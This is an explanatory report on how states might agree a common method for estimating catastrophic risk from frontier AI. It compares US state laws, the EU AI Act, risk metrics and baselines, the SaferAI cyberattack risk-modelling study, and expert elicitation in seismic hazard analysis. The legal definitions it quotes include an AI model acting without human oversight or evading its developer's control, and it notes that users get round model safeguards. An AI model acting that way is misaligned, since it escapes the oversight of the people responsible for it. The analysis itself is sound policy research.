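# Agreeing a Common Method for Estimating Catastrophic Risk from Frontier AI Across States

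## What states would have to agree to compare AI catastrophe risks

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies train these models with very large amounts of data and computing power, and people can use them for a wide range of tasks. Some researchers, developers and governments fear that these systems could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping a small group make a biological weapon, running a large cyberattack, or escaping their operators' control. People disagree about how likely these outcomes are.

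States could agree a risk ceiling, a maximum level of estimated risk that a state or developer may not exceed. Other dangerous technologies already have similar limits at national level. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compared nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, and found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk and leave companies to show that they meet it. For a ceiling to work between states, they would also need to count the same harms. If one government counts only deaths from biological weapons while another also counts cyberattacks and financial losses, both can report a risk of 1 in 10,000 and mean different things.

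### What goes into a risk estimate

Suppose analysts estimate that each year there is a 3 in 1,000 chance that a small group uses a certain AI model to release a pathogen that kills more than 1,000 people. The event is a release that causes more than 1,000 deaths, and the risk metric, the quantity analysts use to state the risk, is a yearly probability. The estimate depends on a threat model, which describes the path from the AI system to the harm, including who acts, what steps they take and what results. In this example, one group tries each year, and it must obtain the materials, produce the pathogen and release it effectively. If each step has a 1 in 10 chance of success, the yearly probability is 1 in 1,000. If help from the AI model raises the chance of success at the production step to 3 in 10, the yearly probability becomes 3 in 1,000.

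The numbers in that chain come from very different sources. Testers can learn something about the production step by running the model under an evaluation protocol, a set of written rules covering the tasks, tools, number of attempts and scoring. The result also depends on capability elicitation, the testers' effort to draw out the model's best performance. No test of the model shows how many groups will try in a given year, so analysts estimate that using expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts and combining them.

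Even the tested step needs judgement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering biology questions well does not mean it can help a novice build a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a similar point in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), arguing that information alone may not be enough because an attacker also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials.

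An estimate also needs a baseline, the situation without the AI system, so that analysts can measure the risk the system adds. In the invented case, a state could report the full risk of 3 in 1,000 or only the 2 in 1,000 that the model adds. Even companies use different baselines to measure uplift, which is how much an AI system raises an actor's chance of causing a harm. According to the Forum, in May 2025 OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic used the online resources of 2023.

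Finally, states would have to agree to record their assumptions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) recommends that a risk register, the running list of risks an organisation has identified, should record the scope, assumptions, methods and every later change. Without such a record, a government whose estimate differs from another's cannot tell whether they disagree about the model, the attackers or only the arithmetic.

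### Which events count

Official definitions of a catastrophe already differ. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, gives the most concrete one. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acted without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

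New York's definition of catastrophic risk has nearly the same wording as California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, on 27 March 2026. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the amendment aligned some key definitions with California's. The definition in New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and covers the same kinds of conduct. Two jurisdictions can therefore agree quickly on how to define an event if one is willing to copy the other's definition.

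The EU AI Act defines systemic risk without setting a threshold in deaths or money. *Article 3*, the Act's definitions article, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but gives no rule for combining them. It defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act has a separate category of "serious incident", but that begins with the death of, or serious harm to, one person, far below anything a treaty on catastrophes would cover.

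Its scope is also much wider. The explanatory text in the European Commission's *Recital 110* includes weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and loss of control, much like the American list, but adds harmful bias, disinformation and threats to privacy and democratic values. There is no accepted way to measure a damaged election and a pandemic on the same scale. Ziosi and colleagues point out that criteria built on model capabilities are poorly suited to risks to fundamental rights. The overlap of weapons, cyberattack and loss of control is therefore the most likely starting point for a common definition, though the EU would have to accept leaving out harms that its own law treats as systemic.

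Some of the wording in the American laws would cause problems in a method shared between countries. The words "single incident" exclude damage that accumulates over many incidents. If courts treated each crime separately, ten thousand AI-run frauds of $200,000 each would cause $2 billion in damage without meeting the definition. Both states also exclude information that is publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so the definition already includes a baseline of what people could find without one. Lawful activity of the federal government is excluded too. That makes sense in a state law, but a foreign government would be unlikely to accept an estimate of American risk that omitted the federal government's own use of AI.

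The death threshold is also a choice, and California's legislators have already changed it once. It was more than 100 people in an earlier State Assembly committee analysis of the bill, and more than 50 by September 2025.

### Per year, per model or per developer

A probability has to be stated per unit of exposure, and established industries have such units. Ziosi and colleagues quote the American limit for aircraft, under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For nuclear plants, the usual unit is one year of operation of a reactor or plant.

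A common unit does not by itself make risk estimates comparable. According to Behrens and Özcan, American operators must show that the risk of damage to the reactor core is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, while France has a stricter limit for reactor failure (their text prints it as 105, evidently a slip for 10⁻⁵). In Britain, according to Ziosi and colleagues, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. The American and British figures look identical, but core damage does not always kill anyone, so comparing them requires a model of how often it does. The three countries set these limits under the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose standards, many of them non-binding, leave the detailed thresholds to national authorities.

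AI has no agreed equivalent of the flight-hour as a unit for measuring risk, and the possible units limit total risk differently. If states cap the risk from each model at 1 in 10,000 a year, a developer with four models in service can reach 4 in 10,000, and five such developers can together reach 1 in 500 without breaking the rule. A cap on each developer stops a company from raising its limit by releasing more models, but the total still grows with every new company. Only a yearly cap on everything under a state's jurisdiction limits that state's total. States would then have to settle which of them a risk counts against, because a model trained in one country may help an attacker in a second to kill people in a third.

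Adding up the risks of individual models can overstate the total. If the same attackers would have used whichever model was available, twenty models do not carry twenty times the risk of one. Publishing a model's weights (the numerical parameters needed to run it) creates another problem, because anyone can then download and run the model, the developer cannot withdraw it, and the risk continues for years after release.

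### A hundred deaths or a million

The choice of metric can also reverse which danger looks greater. Suppose scenario A has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 100 people, and scenario B has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing a million. Scenario A is more likely, but scenario B has more expected deaths per year (10, compared with 0.1).

| Metric | Scenario A | Scenario B | Worse scenario |
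|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 0.1 | 10 | B, by a factor of 100 |
| Yearly chance of an event with more than 50 deaths | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | A, by a factor of 100 |
| Yearly chance of an event with more than 100 deaths | 0 | 1 in 100,000 | B; A does not count |

Expected deaths are the probability multiplied by the number killed. The other two rows record only whether an event crosses a threshold. Raising that threshold from 50 to 100, the difference between the two versions of the Californian bill, excludes scenario A, assuming it injures nobody else and does little property damage.

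These differences would affect policy if states agreed a ceiling on risk. Eliminating scenario B would cut expected deaths by 99 per cent but the yearly frequency of events above 50 deaths by only about 1 per cent. A government facing a ceiling on that frequency would do far better to work on scenario A.

Expected deaths can be added across threat models, and they give every death the same weight. They are not necessarily the right measure, though, because here they depend almost wholly on the probability of scenario B, which nobody can check against experience. If the true chance of B is 1 in 10 million, its expected deaths fall to 0.1 a year and equal the other scenario's. A count of events that kill more than 50 people hardly changes when the estimate for B changes, but it treats 51 deaths and a million deaths as the same.

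Risk analysts in hazardous industries often draw a frequency–number (F–N) curve instead of reporting a single number. For every number N, the curve shows F(N), the yearly frequency of events that kill at least N people. Suppose events that kill 100 people have a yearly frequency of 0.001, and events that kill a million have a yearly frequency of 0.00001. F(N) is then 0.00101 up to 100 deaths and 0.00001 from there to a million. Adding up F(N) over every N gives 10.1 expected deaths per year. The curve also shows how often deaths would reach any chosen threshold.

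A regulator can then draw a limit that the curve may not cross, commonly of the form F(N) ≤ C/Nᵃ. C sets how strict the limit is overall, and the exponent a sets how much stricter it becomes as the death toll rises. With a = 0, every event above the cut-off has the same limit, and scenario A uses a hundred times as much of its limit as B. With a = 1, the limit tightens in proportion to deaths, and B uses more of its limit than A. At a = 0.5, they use equal shares. Two governments can therefore disagree about which scenario deserves attention simply because they chose different exponents. Testing cannot determine the right exponent, because it depends on how much worse a society considers one very large disaster than many smaller ones. States that cannot agree on an exponent could still set separate limits at, say, 100, 10,000 and a million deaths.

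### What governments have agreed so far

Most current practice avoids these choices by limiting something easier to observe. Ziosi and colleagues find that frontier AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, levels of model performance that trigger safety measures. The Frontier Model Forum explains that risk thresholds measure the danger directly but are hard to apply reliably because estimates of future risks are uncertain. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed mainly limit training compute, a less direct measure of risk that counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Their suggested thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations.

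There is a good case for using limits on computing as a proxy for risk, because two governments can check a count of operations far more easily than the probability of a pandemic. But better algorithms get the same ability out of less computing, so the limits would need regular revision, as several proposals acknowledge. Capability thresholds have a different gap, since they can stay the same while the number of capable attackers doubles.

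Governments made one attempt to describe good risk assessment jointly on 20 November 2024, when the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links the government bodies that test advanced AI, issued its *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). The network's *Mission statement* (2024), published a day later, names its ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The joint statement is an early common text on method, and it built on work by the G7 and the OECD and on the summits at Bletchley and Seoul.

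It sets out six aspects of risk assessment. An assessment should be actionable, so that its results can inform decisions about safety measures, for instance by comparing estimated risk with a tolerance level defined in advance. It should be transparent about method and results as far as safety, privacy and commercial secrecy allow. It should be comprehensive, using several methods to connect its estimates to a broad range of real harms. It should be multistakeholder, involving industry, academia and civil society, and pairing computer scientists with experts in the risk concerned. It should be iterative, taking place at regular intervals through a system's life, including after release. Finally, it should be reproducible, with enough documentation for independent evaluators to replicate and verify the work.

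Of the six aspects, reproducibility comes closest to what a ceiling would need, because it would let one state rerun another's assessment. Yet two institutes could satisfy all six and still produce figures that can't be compared, such as expected deaths and the annual probability of an event with more than 50 deaths. The statement does not specify an event, metric or baseline, and members expressly keep the flexibility to conduct and adapt assessments as they see fit. Under comprehensiveness, assessors should also consider how AI might help with some of the world's greatest challenges. An institute that subtracted lives saved from lives at risk would report a lower figure than one that did not, and both could cite the statement in support of their method.

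The joint statement, the EU definitions and the California and New York laws contain no government figure for the probability or expected toll of an AI catastrophe. A government may have published one elsewhere, but the reporting rules in these laws don't require it. In California, large developers define their own thresholds and publish summaries of their assessments, but they need not state a probability. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*, a bill, would require minimum standards by July 2028 to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". Officials could hardly apply that phrase consistently without choosing a metric. When California developers assess the risk from models they use only internally, the summaries go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the public records law, so the state could receive a probability that neither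 the public nor any other government sees.

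## How baselines and inputs change an estimate of AI-enabled cyberattack

Cyberattack is a good test case for a common method. Criminals attack companies' computers every day, so analysts have at least some records to start from when estimating how much AI adds to the danger. In December 2025, researchers led by the non-profit SaferAI published a procedure for turning evidence about an AI model into an estimate of harm, and tried it on nine kinds of attack.

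Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They object that the capability thresholds developers rely on do not measure harm. They want analysts to be able to say, for example, that if a model scores above a certain level on a test, they are 90 per cent confident that expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion.

When the danger comes from human attackers, the estimate is a product of four factors:

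expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The work takes six steps. Analysts choose the scenarios, split each one into factors, and estimate every factor for a world without AI. They then pick indicators of AI capability, usually test scores, and ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI with a given score. Finally, a computer combines the answers.

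### From 560 combinations to nine attacks

The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), defines a scenario by who attacks, whom they attack and how. It classifies attackers on a scale, taken from the research organisation RAND, that runs from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). Combining lists of attackers, targets and techniques can give 560 scenarios, which the study narrows to nine.

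| Attack | Attacker | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing to redirect an invoice payment | Amateur with up to $1,000 (OC1) | Small or medium-sized firm |
| Data theft and extortion using bought passwords | One to three people with about $10,000 (OC2) | Data-rich body such as a clinic or law firm |
| Theft and resale of login details | One to three people with about $10,000 (OC2) | Small or medium-sized firm |
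| Flooding a service with traffic | Crime syndicate with up to $1 million (OC3) | Bank, retailer or telecoms company |
| Ransomware | About ten people with $1 million (OC3) | Small or medium-sized firm |
| Ransomware | About ten people with $1 million (OC3) | Large firm |
| Sabotage | Leading cyber-capable institution (OC4) | Regional electricity utility |
| Sabotage | Leading cyber-capable institution (OC4) | Multi-state electricity utility |
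| Espionage | Top cyber unit of a leading state (OC5) | Maker of missiles and aircraft |

The choice of scenarios affects the estimate. Murray and colleagues kept only attacks in which they expected AI to help noticeably, so the nine scenarios are not a fair sample of cybercrime, and AI was likely from the start to raise the estimated losses in most of them. They also favoured kinds of attack that had happened before, which tends to leave out those that only AI makes possible.

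To estimate the chance of success, they split each attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' behaviour. Its 14 tactics include getting into a network, gaining higher privileges and moving from one machine to the next. Experts estimate the chance of success at each step, assuming the attacker has completed the one before. As in the earlier pathogen example, the attacker has to succeed at every step, so the chances are multiplied.

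Small differences in the inputs compound when an estimate multiplies the chances of success at each step of an attack. If an attack has five steps and one panel gives each a 40 per cent chance of success, its estimate for the whole attack is about 1 per cent. A second panel that gives each step a 46 per cent chance gets about 2 per cent.

Breaking an estimate into more steps does not always improve it. Murray and colleagues point out in the methodology paper that an expert can often judge a broad question, such as whether a state's hackers will get into a network, from general knowledge of how such attempts end. Narrow questions are easier to match to an AI test, but they leave out routes that nobody thought to list, and each expert may imagine a different route when answering.

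### A world without AI

The baseline is meant to describe attackers who have no AI, or whose AI is too weak to solve even the easiest test task used later in the method. Murray and colleagues argue that their data fit this description because most of the figures come from before attackers widely adopted AI. They note that GPT-4o solved only 12.5 per cent of the tasks in one set of hacking tests in May 2024. But the tasks it solved presumably included some of the easy ones, so the baseline may include a little AI help. That would make the risk added by AI look smaller than it is.

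The records are also incomplete because victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations and attackers publish very little about failed attempts. Sources give widely different values for the same statistic. One cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline model, and the researchers usually accepted the expert's proposed changes.

The researchers also tested whether such a review would catch mistakes. According to the methodology paper, they gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting explanations, and he objected to all three. This is reassuring about gross errors, but they tested only one reviewer, and spotting a planted mistake is easier than knowing the true figure.

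### Turning a test score into a probability

The researchers rely on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that testers can run on any model, for evidence about AI. They considered controlled studies of people working with and without AI, and exercises in which experts try to draw out dangerous behaviour. Both give fuller evidence, but they are expensive and their results apply only to the model tested.

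The researchers chose two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench contains about 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, which analysts can rank by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Its 47 tasks have no reliable difficulty ranking, so the researchers had an AI model rank them in four different ways, merged the lists, and asked a human expert to check part of the result.

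The experts then estimate, for example, the chance that a ransomware gang would get into a small company's network using an AI that reliably solves a particular task and everything easier, but mostly fails on anything harder. They do this for several tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a curve from capability to probability. An analyst can then use the curve to look up the risk from a new model without consulting the experts again.

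However, real models do not fail in such an orderly way. In the best BountyBench result that Murray and colleagues had, an OpenAI system built on the o3 model found the flaws in five tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in difficulty. To place the system on the curve, they added up these ranks to get 113 and looked for the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks add up to no more than that. The first 14 tasks add up to 105, so they treated the system as able to solve tasks 1 to 14.

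That is one reasonable rule among several. For Cybench, where they often had only an overall score, they assumed that a model solving about half the tasks had solved the easier half. The same rule would place the OpenAI system at task 5 on BountyBench, since it solved five. A cautious regulator might instead count a system that solves task 41 as level 41. A treaty that named the benchmark but not the rule would leave each state to choose its own.

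The level used to represent the best available AI varies even within the study. The human experts had assessed only five tasks per benchmark, so the researchers rounded down to the nearest assessed task. On Cybench, the version of the model using human experts therefore represented the best available AI with a puzzle that the fastest human team solved in 11 minutes, while the version using simulated experts used one that took 43 minutes. On BountyBench, the researchers say they rounded down to a task ranked 13, but their table ranks that task 16, above the cut-off. If the table is right, they should have rounded down to the task ranked 3.

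### Nine experts and five simulated ones

The human estimates came from a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, discuss their answers and then answer again. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Experienced forecasters led the discussion between the two rounds.

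The nine assessed only one scenario, ransomware against a small or medium-sized firm. Even that required 50 sets of estimates from each person, and the researchers say the process takes weeks or months.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent while a count has no upper limit. They also disagreed about how criminals work. Some argued that AI would not bring in many new gangs, because the hard part of joining a ransomware operation is getting accepted. The LockBit group, for instance, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could reuse old, freely available ransomware code. Benchmark scores could not settle this disagreement, or the one about whether an AI that is good at hacking would be any better at negotiating a ransom.

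Some of the answers look like mistakes. One expert gave a value that was a third of the no-AI baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of people. They wrote five descriptions of cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds and had the model answer as each one. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

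The simulated experts' answers can be compared with the humans' only in the ransomware scenario. Their probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average and never more than 15 per cent away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70 per cent. Because the factors multiply, the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was much larger, in places by more than ten times. Small errors in the probabilities also compound. If the simulated experts were 6 per cent too low on each of five steps, their estimate of the chance of a successful attack would be about a quarter too low.

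Murray and colleagues accept that the totals from the simulated experts may be systematically too low, which affects eight of their nine scenarios. Most governments would probably also object to a ceiling on AI risk that depends on estimates written by a product of one of the companies the ceiling is meant to restrain, particularly if that company is based in a rival state.

### What the estimates showed

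With AI at the level of October 2025, estimated losses rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. They rose much further for an imagined AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across scenarios. Murray and colleagues warn against using the exact numbers for decisions and present them for other experts to criticise.

The largest increase at the 2025 level was in the phishing scenario. Yet neither benchmark tests phishing or any other social engineering, as the researchers acknowledge. The simulated experts justified the increase by pointing out that AI models can already write personalised emails and gather information about victims. Their reasoning is plausible, but it means the largest increase rested mainly on the model's general knowledge about AI and little on the test scores.

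In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, the estimated losses fell. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. There was also a statistical reason. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the researchers fitted a distribution whose mean is

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

The estimated risk can fall even when a simulated expert expects AI to help attackers. Suppose the baseline for some quantity has a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 2 and a highest value of 15, which gives a mean of 4. If the expert raises the most likely value to 2.5 but gives a narrower range, from 1 to 5, the mean falls by a third, to about 2.7. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, so part of the apparent fall may come from this.

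A Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values and repeats the process many times. This produces a spread of possible yearly losses, which widened in almost every scenario as the assumed AI became more capable. For the ransomware scenario, the human estimates were so lopsided that the mean exceeded three-quarters of the simulated outcomes. Whether a model stays under a ceiling could therefore depend on whether the ceiling applies to the mean or the median.

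### What a 2026 workshop left open

Specialists do not yet accept this procedure, or any other, as standard. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, concluded that there is no consensus on the state of the art. Three of the SaferAI researchers, including Murray, co-wrote the paper, so this conclusion does not come only from rivals. The lack of consensus is already a practical problem in Europe, where the Code of Practice under the EU AI Act calls on developers to use "state of the art" methods to model systemic risks but does not define the term.

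The main difficulty Jackson and colleagues describe is that risk assessment in nuclear power and aerospace assumes engineers can list in advance most of the ways a system might fail. No such list exists for a general-purpose AI, because it works in open-ended settings, its errors can be hard to notice, and nobody can work out its reasoning from a diagram of its parts. They compare the scenario method with a second proposal, which sets risk thresholds using a Bayesian network, a map of how events depend on one another. They also list questions that both methods leave open, including how much of the range of possible harms a model should cover, how to combine different kinds of evidence, how to check a model against reality, and who should build and maintain it.

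Checking estimates against real outcomes may be the hardest part. If a model predicts that losses will grow tenfold and they do not, some part of the model is wrong. Murray and colleagues count this testability as an advantage over vague words such as "significant". They propose publishing predictions before the results of studies on AI-assisted attackers are known. But AI capabilities and attackers' habits are changing at the same time, so even a sharp rise in ransomware would be hard to attribute to a particular level of AI capability.

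Two other limits matter more for a ceiling on catastrophes than for everyday crime. The experts estimate average values, and Murray and colleagues say this probably understates the total risk when a few rare attacks cause most of the damage. They recommend modelling these attacks separately. Their nine scenarios also do not add up to a total. To test a model against a general ceiling, analysts would have to estimate each scenario's share of all cybercrime, and two states could estimate it differently.

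### One AI model, two verdicts

Suppose two states use the same scenario, formula and data, and agree that no new AI model may add more than $200 million a year to losses from one kind of attack. In this example, whose numbers are invented, there are 400 attacks a year, and each successful one costs $50 million.

| Situation | Chance of success | Successful attacks a year | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
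| No AI | 1% | 4 | $200 million |
| AI models already public | 2% | 8 | $400 million |
| New model released as well | 2.5% | 10 | $500 million |

Two states do the arithmetic correctly but reach different decisions about a new model because they use different baselines. One compares the model with a world without AI, finds $300 million in added losses and blocks the release. The other compares it with the models attackers can already use, finds $100 million in added losses and allows the release.

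Using existing models as the baseline measures the harm a government would prevent by stopping this release, which is $100 million a year. It would be odd to attribute the other $200 million to the new model, because attackers can cause that much harm without it. However, if the baseline moves with each release, ten models that each add $100 million can raise losses by $1 billion without breaking the rule, as they could under a separate cap on each model. A fixed baseline would prevent this, but a state might end up blocking harmless models because earlier ones had already used up the allowance.

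With a moving baseline, the estimate for a model also depends on the order of release. If two companies build equally capable models, the whole increase in risk is attributed to the first one released and none to the second.

The SaferAI method uses the no-AI baseline, but it also estimates total loss at each level of capability. If states published those totals, each could subtract its preferred baseline and at least see why it disagreed with the others. They could also agree on two limits, one on the total loss added since a fixed year and another on the loss a single release may add.

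Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, estimate absolute risk, without subtracting a baseline, and place the likelihood and severity of harm in broad bands, for instance one for each power of ten. They argue that precise figures are not credible for events with little history. In the invented case, losses of $200 million, $400 million and $500 million would all fall in the band from $100 million to $1 billion. That band would not overstate the estimate's precision, but it would be no use for enforcing this ceiling.

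Even if the states agreed on the baseline, other inputs could change whether the release passes. Suppose the more permissive state accepts that the new model will also lead more people to attempt attacks, raising the number of attacks from 400 to 500. Its estimate of yearly losses becomes $625 million, $225 million more than with existing models, and the release now fails in that state too.

The company's safeguards could lower the estimate. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of the AI, because users can still get round the protections on even the most advanced models. If safeguards in the example kept half the attackers from using the new model, and those attackers used the public ones instead, losses would be $450 million and the added harm only $50 million. A developer would therefore have an incentive to argue that the estimate should assume strong safeguards, and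 the rules on bank capital show how far such self-interest can go. The researchers also left out improvements in defence, because they think attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders.

The choice between mean and median can matter just as much. If eight of nine experts put the added loss at $100 million and the ninth puts it at $1.5 billion, the median is $100 million, well under the ceiling, but the mean is about $256 million.

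### How two US administrations priced the same tonne of carbon

Climate policy has already produced a dispute of this kind. The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in money, of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. US agencies used it to weigh the costs of regulations against their benefits. The models behind it estimate the warming a tonne of emissions causes and the economic damage from that warming over several centuries, then convert the future damage into its present value.

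That conversion depends heavily on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which analysts reduce the value of future losses. At 2 per cent a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $13.80 today. At 3 per cent it counts as $5.20, and at 7 per cent as about 12 cents. Analysts also have to decide whose damage to count, since most of the harm from American emissions falls outside the United States.

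The first Trump administration kept the inherited models but focused on damage within the United States and applied higher discount rates, which cut the estimate to a small fraction of its previous level. The Biden administration went back to counting damage worldwide, and the Environmental Protection Agency later adopted lower discount rates and updated models, which raised the estimate well above its earlier level. On 20 January 2025, President Trump's executive order *Unleashing American Energy* disbanded the interagency group that produced the estimates and withdrew its documents. The order also directed the agency to consider dropping the calculation from federal permitting and regulatory decisions.

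These changes took place within one country, where officials had the same models and much the same data. A state that hosts an AI developer could also choose to count only domestic losses. If 30 per cent of the losses in the cyberattack example fell inside its borders, it would count $90 million of the $300 million that the new model adds compared with a world without AI, and the model would pass under the stricter baseline as well.

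## Expert panels on earthquakes and on AI

The dispute over the price of carbon was partly political, because each administration had reasons to prefer its own figure. Expert panels can also reach very different estimates on the same question from much the same evidence. In the 1980s, two American teams estimated the danger from earthquakes at the same nuclear power plants, and their average results differed by factors of ten or more.

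The work followed advice from the US Geological Survey, which had reconsidered whether an earthquake like the one in Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886 could happen again there or elsewhere on the eastern seaboard. Because large earthquakes are so rare in the eastern United States, the records provide very little evidence, and both teams relied heavily on experts. The experts had to judge where earthquakes start, how often they occur, how large they are, and how much the shaking weakens with distance. Analysts use such judgements to calculate how often per year the shaking at a site will exceed a given level.

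Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government laboratory, studied 69 sites for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It questioned its experts individually and then combined their answers. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, put its geoscientists into teams and questioned each team. EPRI's own analysts used a weighted set of models to estimate how shaking weakens with distance.

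A review by the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, found that the two studies ranked the sites in about the same order of danger, but that Livermore's figures were consistently higher. The reviewers attributed the gap to how the teams had questioned their experts, even though the industry's lower figures might suggest bias.

### Why the averages were so far apart

Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) found that the gap between the medians was much smaller than the gap between the means. Their report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, was the work of a seven-member committee that the Commission, the US Department of Energy and EPRI had set up in 1993. The US Department of Energy (1992) had also judged the medians stable, and noted that Livermore used more models of ground shaking than EPRI did, covering a large range of opinion.

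As in the earlier example of nine cyberattack estimates, a few very high figures can pull the mean far above the median. In Livermore's study, one ground-motion expert's model could dominate the upper end of the results, especially at sites on rock. Critics questioned how that expert had adapted data from the western United States to the east.

Livermore's researchers offered two explanations for the gap. In 1987 they listed three technical differences: the smallest earthquake each team counted, the models of ground shaking, and a correction for local ground conditions that only Livermore made. These differences accounted for the gap numerically but did not explain why competent experts had supplied such different inputs. A later Livermore study attributed the gap to the way the teams had elicited the experts' judgements. The National Research Council reports that once researchers allowed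 for this, the means differed only by small factors. Budnitz and colleagues are more cautious, saying that no completely satisfactory explanation emerged, although many specialists suspected the elicitation procedure.

### What the 1997 guidelines recommend

The committee's sponsors asked for instructions clear enough that different organisations, working independently, would get comparable results. States would need equally clear instructions to enforce a common risk ceiling. The committee concluded that many of the worst mistakes were procedural, so most of its advice concerns how to use experts.

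It set out four levels of study. The choice depends on how important, complex and disputed a question is, and on the money available.

| Level | Who makes the judgement | How |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One integrator | Reads the published research |
| 2 | One integrator | Also questions the researchers behind it and people with local knowledge |
| 3 | One integrator | Also brings the rival researchers together to debate |
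| 4 | A panel, led by a facilitator who is also the integrator | Each member evaluates all the competing explanations, and the facilitator combines the results |

An integrator is the person or small team that turns conflicting expert views into one distribution of possible values and takes responsibility for it. In an example from Budnitz and colleagues, an analyst studying an ordinary bridge in Illinois could read earlier hazard studies and write up the range of views. If a dispute about ancient earthquakes decided whether the state received federal money to strengthen the bridge, the analyst might hold workshops on that dispute and keep the rest of the study simple.

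The guidelines also distinguish proponents, who argue for one explanation, from evaluators, who weigh all the explanations, including those of rivals, and give each a degree of credibility. The same person can do both at different times, but members of a level 4 panel must act as evaluators, and the facilitator has to deal with anyone who keeps acting as a proponent.

At every level, the aim is to represent "the center, the body, and the range" of views that informed specialists would hold if they did the study themselves. Members of a level 4 panel therefore first give their own estimates, with their uncertainty, and then estimate how opinion is distributed across the whole informed community. The two can differ, since an expert who thinks a fault can produce a magnitude 7 earthquake may know that most colleagues put the limit at 6.5.

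The committee wanted experts to agree that a combined distribution fairly represented the wider community. It did not expect them to settle on one scientific model, or even on one set of probabilities. In its own workshops, experts still disagreed about which single model they would choose, but they assigned remarkably similar weights across the whole range of models. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because the people who designed the method ran the workshops.

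The committee distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which should shrink with research, from aleatory uncertainty, which should remain. With thousands of years of earthquake records, experts would disagree much less about how often the ground shakes, but nobody could predict how hard it would shake next year. Disagreement between experts is mostly epistemic.

### Equal weights or weights by record

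The simplest way to combine the answers of a panel that disagrees is to give every expert the same weight. Budnitz and colleagues accept equal weights only after the experts have shared their evidence and questioned each other. They allow the integrator to reduce the influence of an extreme view when equal weights would misrepresent the views of the wider community. Because this gives the integrator considerable power, they also recommend independent reviewers who follow the study from the start.

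Roger Cooke, a mathematician whose 1991 book the committee drew on, proposed a different rule that leaves less to discretion. Each expert first answers test questions from the field, whose answers the analysts already know or soon will. For each question, the expert gives a low value with a 5 per cent chance of being too high, a middle value, and a high value with a 5 per cent chance of being too low. Over 20 questions, the true answer should fall below the range about once, above it about once, and within it about nine times on each side of the middle value.

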